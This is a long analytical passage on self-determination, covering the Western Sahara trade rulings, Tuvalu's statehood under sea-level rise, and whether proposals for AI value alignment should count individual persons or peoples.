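The European Union had a more direct commercial interest in Western Sahara, most of which Morocco controls. In 2016 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), held that a trade agreement with Morocco did not cover the territory, because the people of Western Sahara were a third party and had not consented. In 2019 the EU and Morocco responded with agreements that expressly covered Western Saharan farm produce and waters. The European Commission consulted local officials and organisations, and reported that most supported the trade agreement. The Polisario Front challenged the agreements in court.

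On 4 October 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) upheld the challenge to the EU's trade agreements with Morocco. According to the CJEU's *The 2019 EU-Morocco trade agreements regarding fisheries and agricultural products* (2024), the agreements breached the principle of self-determination and the rule that a treaty cannot affect a third party without its consent.

The European Commission had consulted the population of Western Sahara, but the right to self-determination belongs to the territory's people. The EU's Court of Justice held that most current residents are not part of that people, and that most of the people have been displaced. This distinction protects the Sahrawis from a government that moves its own citizens into the territory and then asks them for consent. But the court did not explain how to identify who belongs to the people, a problem the UN had failed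 to resolve in the 1990s.

They also allowed consent to be presumed under three conditions:

- The agreement must not impose obligations on the people.
- The people itself must receive a specific, tangible, substantial and verifiable benefit, in proportion to the use of its resources, and that use must be sustainable.
- A regular mechanism must check that the benefit arrives.

To defeat the presumption, Polisario would have to show that the agreement failed the conditions; its opposition alone would not be enough. The 2019 agreements did fail them, but the NUS Centre for International Law says the test departs from the 2016 case law, and Pelliconi, in *CJEU's Landmark Ruling on the EU-Morocco Agreements*, calls the result a "bittersweet victory" for Polisario.

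Requiring explicit consent to everything could block arrangements that help a scattered people, much as strictly refusing to recognise South African acts would have harmed Namibians. Presuming consent makes sense when nobody can answer, but Polisario could, and had gone to court to do so. The presumption also changes the test from what a people wants to what is good for it, which is how colonial powers described their duties under Article 73 of the UN Charter.

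The EU's leaders said on the day of the judgments that they would continue to strengthen relations with Morocco, according to Baker McKenzie (2024). The judges had let the trade preferences continue for twelve months. On 3 October 2025, just before that period ended, the EU and Morocco signed a new arrangement that restored preferences for goods from the territory. The EU relied on presumed consent rather than seeking Polisario's agreement, and it promised money for projects in the territory and for refugees in the Algerian camps.

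Labels on the produce name Morocco's administrative regions, although the CJEU ruled in another case in October 2024 that melons and tomatoes from the territory must be labelled "Western Sahara". In November 2025 an attempt in the European Parliament to block the labelling rules fell one vote short of the absolute majority it needed. The promised benefits are also questionable as evidence of consent, because the EU already sent humanitarian aid to the camps and refugees need that aid regardless of the trade.

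### Resolution 2797 and the end of the UN mission

The UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2797 (2025)* on 31 October 2025 with 11 votes in favour. Russia, China and Pakistan abstained, and Algeria did not vote. The resolution calls for talks based on Morocco's 2007 autonomy proposal that lead to a solution providing for the self-determination of the people of Western Sahara. It states that genuine autonomy "could represent a most feasible outcome". This wording does not require autonomy or rule out independence, and the parties may submit other ideas.

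In the UN Security Council's *The situation concerning Western Sahara* (2025), the American delegate urged the parties to use Morocco's plan as the "only basis" for a solution, while South Korea's delegate said the resolution should not prejudge the talks. Human Rights Watch's *Western Sahara People's Self-Determination at Risk* (2026) criticised the Council for endorsing only a plan that does not offer independence.

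Three rounds of talks in Washington and Madrid in 2026 produced no agreement. García (2026) reports in *Boulos desmonta el relato de Bourita sobre el Sáhara Occidental* that even the American envoy, Massad Boulos, whose government favours the Moroccan plan, acknowledged this in September.

The United States then proposed renewing the UN mission in Western Sahara, but its draft made autonomy the sole basis for negotiations and removed the word "Referendum" from the mission's name, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Les projets rivaux de la Russie et des États-Unis bloqués à l'ONU* (2026). The draft won 11 votes on 30 October 2026, but Russia vetoed it. Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026) reports that a Russian draft for a simple one-year extension received only three votes.

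The mission's mandate expired the next day, after 35 years. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said its departure "does not abrogate" the people's right to self-determination, according to Pan-African News Wire's *UN ‘Stands Ready’ to Keep Supporting Peace Efforts as MINURSO Mission Ends* (2026). His envoy, Staffan de Mistura, remains in his post. The first peacekeepers left in mid-November, and El Español's *Marruecos recibe al embajador de EEUU ante la ONU* (2026) gives 31 January as the deadline for the rest.

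Morocco promised to keep to the ceasefire, but its foreign minister called the reference to a referendum an "anachronism", according to bdnews24's *UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026).

### Whether an outsider may narrow the options

Supporters of the Moroccan plan can claim that autonomy respects self-determination. Resolution 2625 allows outcomes other than independence, and the UN left separate independence off the ballot in Southern Cameroons in 1961. They can also argue that a limited choice is better than a full one that nobody will organise, and after 35 years without a referendum, this argument deserves to be taken seriously.

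This argument is partly circular, however. Autonomy looks feasible largely because the United States, France and other powers support it, and independence looks unrealistic partly because they don't. A government that helps make an option impossible cannot then cite its impossibility as a neutral fact. The war in Cameroon also makes the 1961 plebiscite a poor model.

What happens if voters say no matters more than the number of options on the ballot. In 1999 Indonesia offered East Timor autonomy, and the UN held a vote on that offer alone. The ballot paper stated that rejecting the offer would lead to separation from Indonesia, and 78.5 per cent of voters rejected it. Morocco's 2007 proposal for Western Sahara also promises a referendum on autonomy, but does not provide for independence if voters refuse. If Morocco would remain in control either way, voters could choose only the terms on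 which it governed them. Morocco would also consult the "populations" concerned, which could include the residents whom the EU judges distinguished from the people of Western Sahara.

An outsider may decide what to do with its own money and troops. The United States could decline to pay for an independent Western Sahara and still let Sahrawis vote for one. That would make independence less attractive but leave the decision with them. Taking independence off the ballot, or helping Morocco hold the territory until Sahrawis accept its offer, would take the decision away from them.

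A people can also agree to limit its own choice. Kanak leaders did this when they accepted a long wait and a shared electorate in New Caledonia. The Frente Polisario has not agreed to a vote that leaves out independence. Its 2007 plan, the basis for its latest proposal (Frente Polisario, 2025), would let voters choose between independence, integration with Morocco and self-government.

Outsiders can also narrow a people's choice by postponing it. In November 2025 the Security Council endorsed an American plan for Gaza in resolution 2803. Under the plan, conditions for a path to Palestinian self-determination may exist once the Palestinian Authority has reformed and reconstruction has advanced. Reconstruction may well have to come before a vote, but requiring a people to satisfy outsiders first puts them close to the position that General Assembly resolution 1514 tried to abolish in 1960.

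### Whether the duties change conduct

Critics argue that these duties are barely enforced, and the record largely supports them. Indonesia held East Timor for 24 years. Morocco has stayed in Western Sahara, and Israel in the Palestinian territory, for about half a century or more. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against an ally. The United States recognised Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara in 2020 and faced no obvious penalty.

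Domestic and regional courts have had more effect. The 2024 judgments were the first in which the EU's court annulled an EU agreement for violating international law, according to Verfassungsblog (2024). The EU left fishing out of the deal it signed a year later but quickly restored the trade preferences, so the judgments did more to change the terms of European trade than to redirect it.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund sold its shares in the Israeli telecoms company Bezeq in December 2024, after its ethics council took a stricter view of companies that serve the settlements. But in November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended such ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules, partly because the existing rules might have forced the fund to sell shares in large American technology companies.

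East Timor is the best evidence that refusing recognition matters. By 1982 support for it in the General Assembly had shrunk to 50 votes against 46, and the Assembly did not vote on it again for years. But the territory stayed on the UN's list of non-self-governing territories. When Indonesia's ruler Suharto fell in 1998 during a financial crisis, the dispute was still open for Portugal and the UN to negotiate, and this led to the 1999 vote. Militias backed by the Indonesian army killed more than a thousand people around the vote, and Australia, which had once recognised the annexation, led the force that restored order. East Timor became independent in 2002.

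West Papua, a former Dutch colony, had no such open dispute. In 1969 Indonesia selected about 1,000 Papuans, who, under heavy pressure, voted unanimously to remain part of Indonesia, and the General Assembly took note of the result. After Suharto fell, Papuans demanded independence too, but Indonesia gave them only an autonomy law. The comparison is imperfect because Indonesia had a stronger claim to Papua, which the Netherlands had governed as part of the Dutch East Indies, than to East Timor. But Indonesia faced both demands within a few years, and it allowed a vote only in the territory whose annexation the UN had never accepted.

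## Tuvalu and the claims of future generations

The Sahrawis in the Algerian camps have lost the use of most of their land, but it will still exist if a settlement ever lets them return, whereas the people of Tuvalu may have no land to return to. Tuvalu, formerly the Ellice Islands, is a Pacific state of nine low coral islands with about 26 square kilometres of land. Salt in the soil and drinking water may drive people out long before the sea covers the islands. Tuvalu has been independent since 1978, so nobody disputes its people's right to govern themselves. It is unclear whether they would keep that right, and their state, if they all lived elsewhere, and whether Tuvaluans not yet born have any claim in the matter.

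### A state meant to outlast its land

In a constitution that took effect on 1 October 2023, Tuvalu (2023) declared that the state "shall remain in perpetuity" even if it loses its physical territory. Section 2 defines the country's area by the coordinates of its baselines, the lines from which a coastal state measures its territorial sea and fishing zone. These baselines stay fixed even if the coast retreats. Tuvalu earns much of its public revenue by selling foreign fleets the right to fish in its waters, so fixed baselines could help support a population that had left.

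Kofe (2023), in *Tuvalu constitution updated*, presents the amendment as consistent with the country's foreign policy. According to EDO (2023), an Australian environmental law centre whose staff helped draft section 2, that policy is to establish relations only with countries that recognise Tuvalu's statehood and maritime boundaries as permanent. Tuvalu needs such a policy because a state's constitution cannot bind other states.

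### The Falepili treaty

In November 2023, Australia and Tuvalu signed the Falepili Union, a treaty named after a Tuvaluan word for caring for one's neighbours. It took effect in August 2024. Under the treaty, Australia accepts Tuvalu's claim that its statehood will continue despite sea-level rise, and gives Tuvaluans a way to move to Australia. In return, Tuvalu needs Australia's agreement to any security or defence arrangement with another state. Either country can withdraw with a year's notice.

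Australia offers Tuvaluans 280 permanent visas a year and draws the winners at random. Devpolicy Blog's *The first Falepili Union visa ballot* (2025) reports that 8,750 people applied between 16 June and 18 July 2025. Tuvalu's 2022 census counted 10,643 residents. These figures overstate the share of residents who applied because, as a reader of the article pointed out, husbands and wives often applied separately and listed the same children, and some applicants already lived in New Zealand or Australia. A second ballot, for 280 more places, closed on 1 June 2026, according to Legit.ng's *Australia Announces Country Whose Citizens Can Apply for Permanent Residency Visa*.

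Many applicants may have no plan to leave soon. Winners need no job offer and can wait years to use the visa, so a family can treat it as insurance. At 280 a year, the whole population would take 30 to 40 years to leave, and Devpolicy Blog notes that open labour agreements elsewhere have generally not emptied a country. Still, the treaty leaves the people's future to thousands of household decisions. Even if each family chose sensibly, the islands could end up with too few people to keep a school or clinic open, without anyone having voted for that.

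The security clause worried many Tuvaluans, who thought it gave away sovereignty. The prime minister who signed the treaty lost his seat in January 2024, and his successor shared some of the concern but kept the treaty. This is fairly good evidence that Tuvalu consented, although the right to withdraw will be harder to use as more families depend on the visas.

### What the climate opinion requires

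In July 2025 the International Court of Justice answered the General Assembly's question about what states must do on climate change. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) contains binding duties and principles that only guide how lawyers interpret those duties.

Customary law obliges states to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate in protecting it. The judges wrote that cooperation on sea-level rise is "not a matter of choice for States but a legal obligation". States must work together towards equitable solutions that take account of the rights of affected states and their populations. The judges did not specify what any particular state must offer, such as land, visas or money, so a government could argue that very little is enough.

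A state that has properly published its baselines under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has no duty to update them when its coast retreats. This supports Tuvalu's fixed coordinates. The International Law Commission's *Final report of the Study Group on sea-level rise* (2025) gives a good reason for the rule. Without it, other states could gain fishing grounds and seabed at the expense of a country losing its land.

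The judges addressed statehood in one cautious sentence, holding that an existing state does not automatically stop being a state when it loses something states normally need, such as territory. Green and Wewerinke-Singh (2025), in *State Continuity, Self-Determination and Sea-Level Rise*, object that lawyers already agreed on this, since states often survive losing control of territory. The sentence also does not cover a state that loses its land and its resident population together, as Tuvalu might.

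The International Court of Justice linked sea-level rise to self-determination because it can displace populations and weaken a state's control of its territory and resources. The Court concluded that sea-level rise is "not without consequences" for the exercise of the right, but did not explain what those consequences are. Völkerrechtsblog's *The ICJ's Historic Nod to Self-Determination and Climate Change Impacts* (2025) points out that the Court had previously applied the right only to decolonisation and occupation. The Court's vice-president, Julia Sebutinde, wanted it to declare that all states must protect the self-determination of the most vulnerable states.

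Intergenerational equity, or fairness between generations, guides the interpretation of law but creates no separate duty that a state could breach. The judges described present generations as "trustees of humanity" who should pass on dignified living conditions. States must therefore consider the interests of future generations when they carry out their existing duties under treaties and customary law. The General Assembly had also asked about the legal consequences for "peoples and individuals" of present and future generations. The judges replied that whether individuals can bring a claim depends on the treaty or other legal instrument. They identified no claim that belongs to unborn people and nobody who could bring one for them.

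### Whether a people needs land

Judge Peter Tomka thought the Court should have been more careful about statehood. He considered both self-determination and statehood heavily tied to territory, so a state whose land disappeared would tend to disappear too. The Montevideo Convention of 1933, the usual source for the criteria of statehood, supports his view because it lists a defined territory and a permanent population. But Galvão Teles and Comar report that the International Law Commission's study group concluded that the convention does not address whether a state continues when the seas rise. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the group also concluded that nobody may deprive a people of its continuing statehood without its consent.

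In 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution that "affirms the continuity of statehood in the face of sea level rise". EJIL: Talk!'s *Concluding the Normative Synergy on State Continuity* reports that 141 states voted for it, but argues that they agreed on the outcome without settling its legal basis or conditions. The United Kingdom voted for it but insisted that it did not develop the Court's opinion. It had earlier told a UN committee that its starting point for statehood was still territory, population, effective government and independence, though other factors might be relevant.

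There are partial precedents for keeping international standing without territory. The Holy See had no territory between 1870 and 1929 but kept up diplomatic relations. The Order of Malta lost its island in 1798 and still exchanges ambassadors with more than 100 countries, though few of them regard it as a state. Neither had a displaced population to look after.

Green and Wewerinke-Singh argue that only a state's people should be able to end it, by dissolving it or merging it with another, and that other states must keep recognising it until then. This seems the better rule. If Tuvalu's statehood were ended against its people's will, they would lose their state as well as their land, and the states that emitted the most greenhouse gases could be among those that benefit.

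But a state that survived without land could do only some of what Tuvalu does now. It could vote at the UN, license fishing and pay for Tuvaluan-language schools abroad, much as Estonia's German council ran schools without a territory. Australian authorities would decide how its citizens' towns in Australia were policed and where they could build. A people can survive without land, as the Chagossians have since 1973, but Tuvaluans have good reason to think they would lose more than a place to live. The preamble to their constitution says that the happiness of Tuvalu's people, "both present and future", depends heavily on the vitality of their island communities.

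### Who may speak for people not yet born

The constitution of Tuvalu gives its future people a right to a secure life, but most courts have been reluctant to treat the unborn as holders of rights. The Philippine Supreme Court came close in *Minors Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), in which a group of children sued through their parents to cancel logging licences covering 3.89 million hectares. The judges let the children sue on behalf of themselves, the rest of their generation and later generations, reasoning that each generation is responsible for preserving nature for the next.

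That ruling only revived a case that a lower court had dismissed. The legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan has pointed out that the children's side did not pursue the case afterwards, and that the children never needed to speak for the unborn, because the constitution already protected the children's own right to a healthy environment.

Germany's 2019 climate law allowed emissions that would have used up most of the country's remaining carbon budget by 2030. In March 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court held that this threatened the freedom of the complainants, many of them young, who would later have to accept drastic restrictions. Parliament tightened the targets within months. The court also held that unborn people do not yet have fundamental rights, either as individuals or as generations. The state has a constitutional duty to protect living conditions for them, but that duty gives nobody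 a right to sue in their name.

The *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations* (2023) reject this distinction. Several dozen legal experts wrote them, so they bind no government. The experts reasoned that human rights treaties set no time limit and that future persons, groups and peoples therefore hold rights, though nobody has a right to be born. They wanted states to provide representatives for future generations, such as guardians or ombudspersons, and to give children and young people a special role because they are closest in time to those generations.

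The UN's *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), which governments adopted by consensus, is more cautious and also not binding. It refers mainly to the needs and interests of future generations and gives nobody the power to sue on their behalf. It takes note of a proposal for a UN special envoy, who could argue for future people but not bring claims.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in an advisory opinion published in July 2025. It recognised a right to a healthy climate and held that this right protects the collective interest of present and future generations as well as the rights of individuals. It encouraged states to open their courts to collective and public-interest suits, which would let living people and organisations raise interests that extend beyond their own lifetimes.

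All these arrangements rely on living people to speak for future generations. A parent, guardian or envoy may do so conscientiously, but future people cannot choose their representative or object to what the representative says. This is Jennings's problem in an extreme form, because nobody can list the members of the group.

### Humphreys and the people alive now

In *Against Future Generations* (2022), the legal scholar Stephen Humphreys argued that the phrase "future generations" does harm because it places the victims of climate change in the future, although many people are already suffering and most of them did little to cause it. The phrase also encourages everyone alive to think of themselves as one group with a shared debt to their descendants, which hides how unequally the living share the blame and the damage. The government of a rich country can promise to protect its citizens'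 grandchildren while refusing to compensate people whom the country's emissions have already harmed.

Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, who co-wrote the article on state continuity, replied with Ayan Garg and Shubhangi Agarwalla in *In Defence of Future Generations* (2023). They objected that he relied too heavily on Western ideas. Many Indigenous and non-Western traditions treat ancestors, the living and descendants as one community, so a duty to descendants does not compete with a duty to the living. In a separate reply, Peter Lawrence argued that international law can and should address injustice both within and between generations.

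These replies show that the two claims can be raised together, as they were in the General Assembly's question to the Court, but not that governments will keep them together. In the Court's opinion, states that suffer climate damage now can claim reparation from a state that breached its duties, whereas future generations receive due regard for their interests. A government that would rather give due regard than make reparation therefore has a reason to talk about the future. This makes Humphreys's objection strong against speeches and declarations, but weaker against cases like the German one, where concern about later decades led to stricter emissions limits in this decade.

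### A people that outlives its members

A people might be able to hold rights that unborn individuals cannot. The Tuvaluan people exists now, and if it survives, it will be the same people in 2150, even though all its present members will be dead. Damage to its future would harm an existing rights holder, and showing that harm would not require identifying the individuals who will be born.

That last advantage matters because of a problem that the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Large policies change who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. Suppose a woman wins a visa in the ballot, meets her husband in Brisbane and has a daughter there. The daughter can hardly complain that she would have been better off growing up on the islands, because without the move she would never have existed. But the Tuvaluan people as a group can complain about losing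 the islands, because the group existed before and after the loss.

The law of self-determination already treats a people as continuing across generations. In 2019 the International Court of Justice held that Mauritius was still entitled to complete its decolonisation, although most Mauritians were born after Britain detached the Chagos Islands in 1965. Canada's treaties with First Nations also remain in force long after their signatories have died.

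However, this argument protects only what belongs to the people as a whole, such as its statehood, land and waters. It does not guarantee food or medical care to any particular Tuvaluan born in 2100, and it does not protect future individuals who belong to no recognised people.

The right of self-determination also does not protect later members of a people from earlier ones. Nauru's case against Australia concerned phosphate mining that had ruined much of the small Pacific island before independence in 1968. But Nauru's own governments continued the mining and, through waste and bad investments, lost most of a trust fund once worth more than A$1 billion. The people's rights against outsiders did not help Nauruans who were born too late to share the money. Tuvalu has had a trust fund since 1987, with donor countries represented on the board. This makes the savings harder to waste but somewhat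 limits Tuvalu's self-government.

A people can also end without anyone wronging it. The grandchildren of today's migrants may come to think of themselves simply as Australians, and they owe nobody a duty to remain Tuvaluan. Tuvalu's constitution declares the state permanent, but two-thirds of the members of Parliament could repeal that clause, and an ordinary Act could change the coordinates. Tuvaluans living today have tried to preserve a state for later generations while leaving them free to give it up.

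## Persons or peoples as the unit of AI deference

The Tuvaluans, the Crees and the Sámi all asked outsiders to deal with them as peoples. Most proposals for AI deference would instead have the AI defer to individual persons, counting each once. The proposals rarely defend this choice, because their main aim was to stop whoever builds a superintelligence from imposing their own wishes on everyone else.

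### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He wanted the first superintelligence to work out what humankind would want under better conditions and act only where the answers agree.

He starts with one man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. The superintelligence would apply the same reasoning to much harder questions. It would model every living person's mind and predict what each would want if they:

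- knew more
- thought faster
- were more the person they wished they were
- had "grown up farther together" with other people

The last condition means the system models how people would influence one another instead of simply collecting isolated opinions. The system would give less weight to a predicted wish if it was uncertain, contradicted the person's other wishes, or was so far from their present views that they could not understand it.

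The system would then combine the wishes, giving more weight to those that many people share and hold strongly, and less to those that others oppose. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent. The system would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes are too chaotic to combine, it should stop or ask its programmers rather than guess.

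The result is only a starting procedure, which humanity's combined volition could replace with a constitution, a legislature or something else. Yudkowsky revised the proposal within two days of writing it, deciding that the rules about degrees of agreement probably did not belong in the starting procedure because they could make that procedure too hard to replace.

Peoples have no standing in Yudkowsky's design because its only inputs are individual minds, though he never argues the point himself. A people can affect the result if its members want similar things or influence one another, but the people as such is not an input. He wrote that the starting procedure would not mention "whether Germany or France gets the Alsace-Lorraines", the kind of question that took up much of the Paris conference.

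This matters a great deal to a small people. Suppose 2,000 people, about one in four million of humanity, live in the valley that the dam would flood. Their objection is strong and clear, and it gets extra weight because it is against something happening. But if millions of people in the province want the electricity, the valley can probably win only if many outsiders would, on reflection, think the decision belongs to the valley. They might well think so, since people often support treaties that protect strangers. Even then, the valley's right would depend on what everyone else thought of it, just as self-government for Southern Cameroons depended on the French-speaking majority.

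Yudkowsky saw a similar danger and admitted that if 80 per cent of humanity formed one coherent bloc, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone. At most, he would have let a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and decide whether to switch the system off.

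He also considered a system that gave each individual their own wish, but rejected it as a starting point because its rules for how individuals interact would be fixed forever, whereas a collective system could later choose to become an individual one. The same argument applies to peoples, since humanity could start as one electorate and hand power to separate peoples later. This is a good argument for being able to correct mistakes, but it relies on a large electorate giving up power over a small one. Bern's voters did this for the Jura, but few other electorates have.

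His case for including everyone rests on a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence. He asks what advice each side could give that the other might accept. Neither would accept a rule that favoured the other's religion or country, but both might accept one that singles out no group, such as including all of humanity. This test rules out a system that defers only to Americans, but not one that defers to every people, because that rule singles out no group either. However, a list of peoples would be much harder to agree on than a list of living persons, which is probably the best practical reason to start with persons.

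### Bostrom's questions and Gabriel's fair principles

Nick Bostrom discussed the proposal in *Superintelligence*, where he called the set of beings whose wishes count the "extrapolation base". He asked whether it should include embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, people not yet born, animals and digital minds. All of these candidates are individuals. Bostrom suggested that the base could begin with the adults alive at the time, who could then decide whether to expand it. Under this arrangement, peoples could gain standing only if individual persons granted it.

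*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) asks how the arrival of superintelligence should change a person's policy views, whatever those views are now, without choosing a moral theory. If someone gives economic equality an emphasis *X* today, *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) is the emphasis they should give it under the special circumstances *Y* that superintelligence would create. The paper groups its criteria under efficiency, allocation, population and process. "Population" refers to the number and treatment of future minds, including artificial ones, not to peoples. Under allocation, the paper argues that everyone should share the benefits because everyone bears the risk, which is again a claim about persons.

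Bostrom and colleagues try to stay fairly neutral between the common moral views and private interests found "amongst influential actors". This makes sense in a paper written for governments and companies to act on, but it favours groups that already have power. Kenya, for example, has more influence than the Endorois. The method could include self-determination, since someone who gives it weight *X* today could ask what weight it deserves once a single system can override every government.

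*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that because people disagree widely about morality, theorists should look for fair principles for AI rather than try to identify the true ones. It considers three ways to find fair principles: looking for beliefs that most moral traditions share, such as support for human rights; asking what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society; and combining people's views by voting or a similar procedure.

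In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) developed this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They argue that the common aim of making AI helpful, honest and harmless gives a system too little guidance when several parties want different things, and doesn't justify the system's conduct to the people it affects. They want AI to follow principles that come from a fair process, which may vary with the context.

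This account accommodates peoples better than Yudkowsky's, because a people can make a claim, as the Endorois did. But a fair process still requires deciding who takes part. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants (2024)* recommends principles that come from fair social deliberation and match "the aspirations of that society". An AI system used in northern Quebec in October 1995 could have taken "that society" to be the Crees, Quebec or Canada, which all wanted different things.

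### Who the companies asked

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. The sample roughly matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 statements online and cast about 38,000 votes on them. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the organisers favoured statements with support in both. Anthropic then trained a small model on the result and called the method Collective Constitutional AI.

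The exercise assumed that the relevant collective was the American public, although people in other countries also used Anthropic's models. The groups it recognised were clusters of people who voted alike and had never identified as a group. A sample of this size would include perhaps 10 to 30 Native Americans. The United States recognises more than 570 tribes, so nearly all would have no member in the sample.

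In a broader consultation in 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and compared their views with its written rules for how its models should behave. It changed some of the rules but declined other changes that participants favoured. The consultation treated humanity as one public. A random sample of 1,000 people from the whole world would have less than a one in a hundred chance of including even one Endorois person.

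A larger sample would include more small peoples, but none of them could refuse anything. The companies chose the participants and decided what to do with their answers, which gave them roughly the discretion that Article 73 gave a colonial power. But both exercises mostly concerned how a chatbot should answer questions, and counting persons is reasonable for that because changes such as making a chatbot more polite don't require a people's consent.

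Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov doubt that current methods can make an AI's morally controversial answers legitimate. According to MINT, their research group, they examined crowdsourced moral judgements, training on people's ratings of a model's answers, and training on a written list of principles. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) reply that these are ways of making a model follow rules, which either experts or the public could choose. They are right, so a company cannot make its rules democratic just by adopting one of these techniques.

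Steingrüber and Baum also explain why asking the public might help. People are uncertain about what is right, and even about whether there is a single right answer, so nobody can justify an AI's rules by proving them correct. Supporters of democratic alignment hope to justify the rules instead by giving everyone affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum think this might justify coercing people through an AI's rules, but they aren't sure. The experience of Cameroon's English speakers is a reason for doubt, since they had a say in parliament but were always outnumbered there.

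Another argument for a large electorate comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 55 per cent chance of choosing the correct option, the majority has about an 84 per cent chance of being correct, and that chance approaches 100 per cent as the electorate grows. But the theorem assumes that the same option is correct for every voter. It could therefore support a large vote on whether the dam is likely to burst, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to flood the valley, because the two sides disagree mainly about what they want.

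### Plural principals and collective control

More recent work focuses more on conflicts between groups. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) asks whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". He borrows the idea of a principal from economics, meaning someone on whose behalf an agent acts. AI systems can fail because they have the wrong objective, because people cannot see what the systems are doing, or because their principals want different things. In his example of a policing system trained on biased arrest records, the communities most affected have the least chance to correct it.

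LaCroix counts affected groups as well as individuals among the principals, and concludes that institutions will have to keep managing conflicts between them. This view fits the history of self-determination better than a single calculation of humanity's wishes does. But it allows a government, a province and an Indigenous community all to be principals, so a system would still need a way to identify which of them may decide about the dam.

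Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, approach the problem through social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions. They describe an AI system as a function:

*f*(*X*, *P*<sub>1</sub>, …, *P*<sub>n</sub>) = *Y*

Here *X* is a request, each *P* is what one stakeholder says it wants, and *Y* is the system's answer. The stakeholders need not be persons. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on university courses, and the stakeholders are education authorities, parents' associations and eight educational institutions.

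The model lets researchers test whether a system treats stakeholders fairly. One standard test, anonymity, requires the system to ignore who is speaking, but Bachmann and colleagues doubt that it suits AI, because some people have more at stake than others. They also discuss group fairness, which requires that a group making up *x* per cent of the stakeholders, after any weighting, be able to influence at least *x* per cent of a series of decisions.

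This would help a permanent minority, but it would not be enough for a people with one interest that matters far more than the rest. If the Sámi were 5 per cent of the stakeholders in a region, they could influence five decisions in a hundred and still lose the one about a mine on their main grazing land. As a partial remedy, the paper suggests taking account of how strongly each decision affects a group.

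The formula also depends on a list of stakeholders chosen in advance. Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, to decide how much weight each group gets. But somebody would first have to choose that council, which raises Jennings's problem again, that the people cannot decide until somebody decides who the people are.

### What Indigenous organisations have asked for

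Indigenous organisations have mostly asked for control over how developers use their knowledge, which taking part in a survey would not give them. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published its CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Under these principles, a people has a say over data about its members, language and land even if every member has agreed to share it.

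Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, put this idea into practice. In 2018 it collected about 300 hours of spoken Māori from some 2,500 people in ten days, and used the recordings to build speech recognition software. It refused to give the data to outside technology companies and wrote a licence that allows the data to be used only for the benefit of Māori. If individual consent were enough, a company could have bought similar recordings one speaker at a time, without any decision by the Māori as a people.

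The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), which came out of two workshops in Hawaii, asked developers to work with particular communities under those communities' own rules. It did not claim to speak for all Indigenous peoples. A single Indigenous seat on an AI company's advisory board would therefore leave much of the paper's request unmet.

The United Nations made AI the theme of its International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples in August 2025. It warned that developers often build AI systems without involving Indigenous peoples, that these systems can misuse Indigenous knowledge, and that data centres can damage Indigenous land. These positions extend the idea of free, prior and informed consent to AI, but they deal with today's data and data centres and barely address what a superintelligence should do when a people refuses something that nearly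 everyone else wants.

### Margalit and Raz on groups that shape their members

In *National Self-Determination* (1990), the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz defended a right of self-determination without treating groups as more important than persons. They argued that some groups, unlike the supporters of a football club, have a culture that shapes many important parts of their members' lives, including work, family, language and ceremonies. They called these "encompassing groups". People usually belong to one by growing up in it, other members recognise them as belonging, and membership matters to how they see themselves.

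Margalit and Raz argued that people do badly when others despise or suppress the culture they grew up in, so members of a cultural group have a strong interest in its prosperity. Self-government often protects that interest, and the group is usually the best judge of whether it needs self-government. The right to self-determination therefore belongs to the group, although its purpose is to serve the members. Margalit and Raz also required an overwhelming and lasting majority in the territory, and protection for everyone else who lives there.

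This is a better argument for peoples than the claim that nations have a mysterious will of their own. It also covers cases that a survey of individuals can miss. No Sámi speaker can keep the language alive alone, and Tuvaluan families may each leave because they expect the others to, even though they would all have preferred that everyone stay.

Someone who counts only persons can reasonably reply that a superintelligence could help the Tuvaluans without treating the people as a separate self. If it understood each Tuvaluan's wishes, it would notice that they all wanted the community to survive, and could help them coordinate. This reply works only if the members care just about getting the right outcome, but most peoples in these disputes also wanted to make the decision themselves. The Mauritians would have had a legitimate complaint even if Britain had correctly guessed what they wanted.

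### Rawls's Law of Peoples

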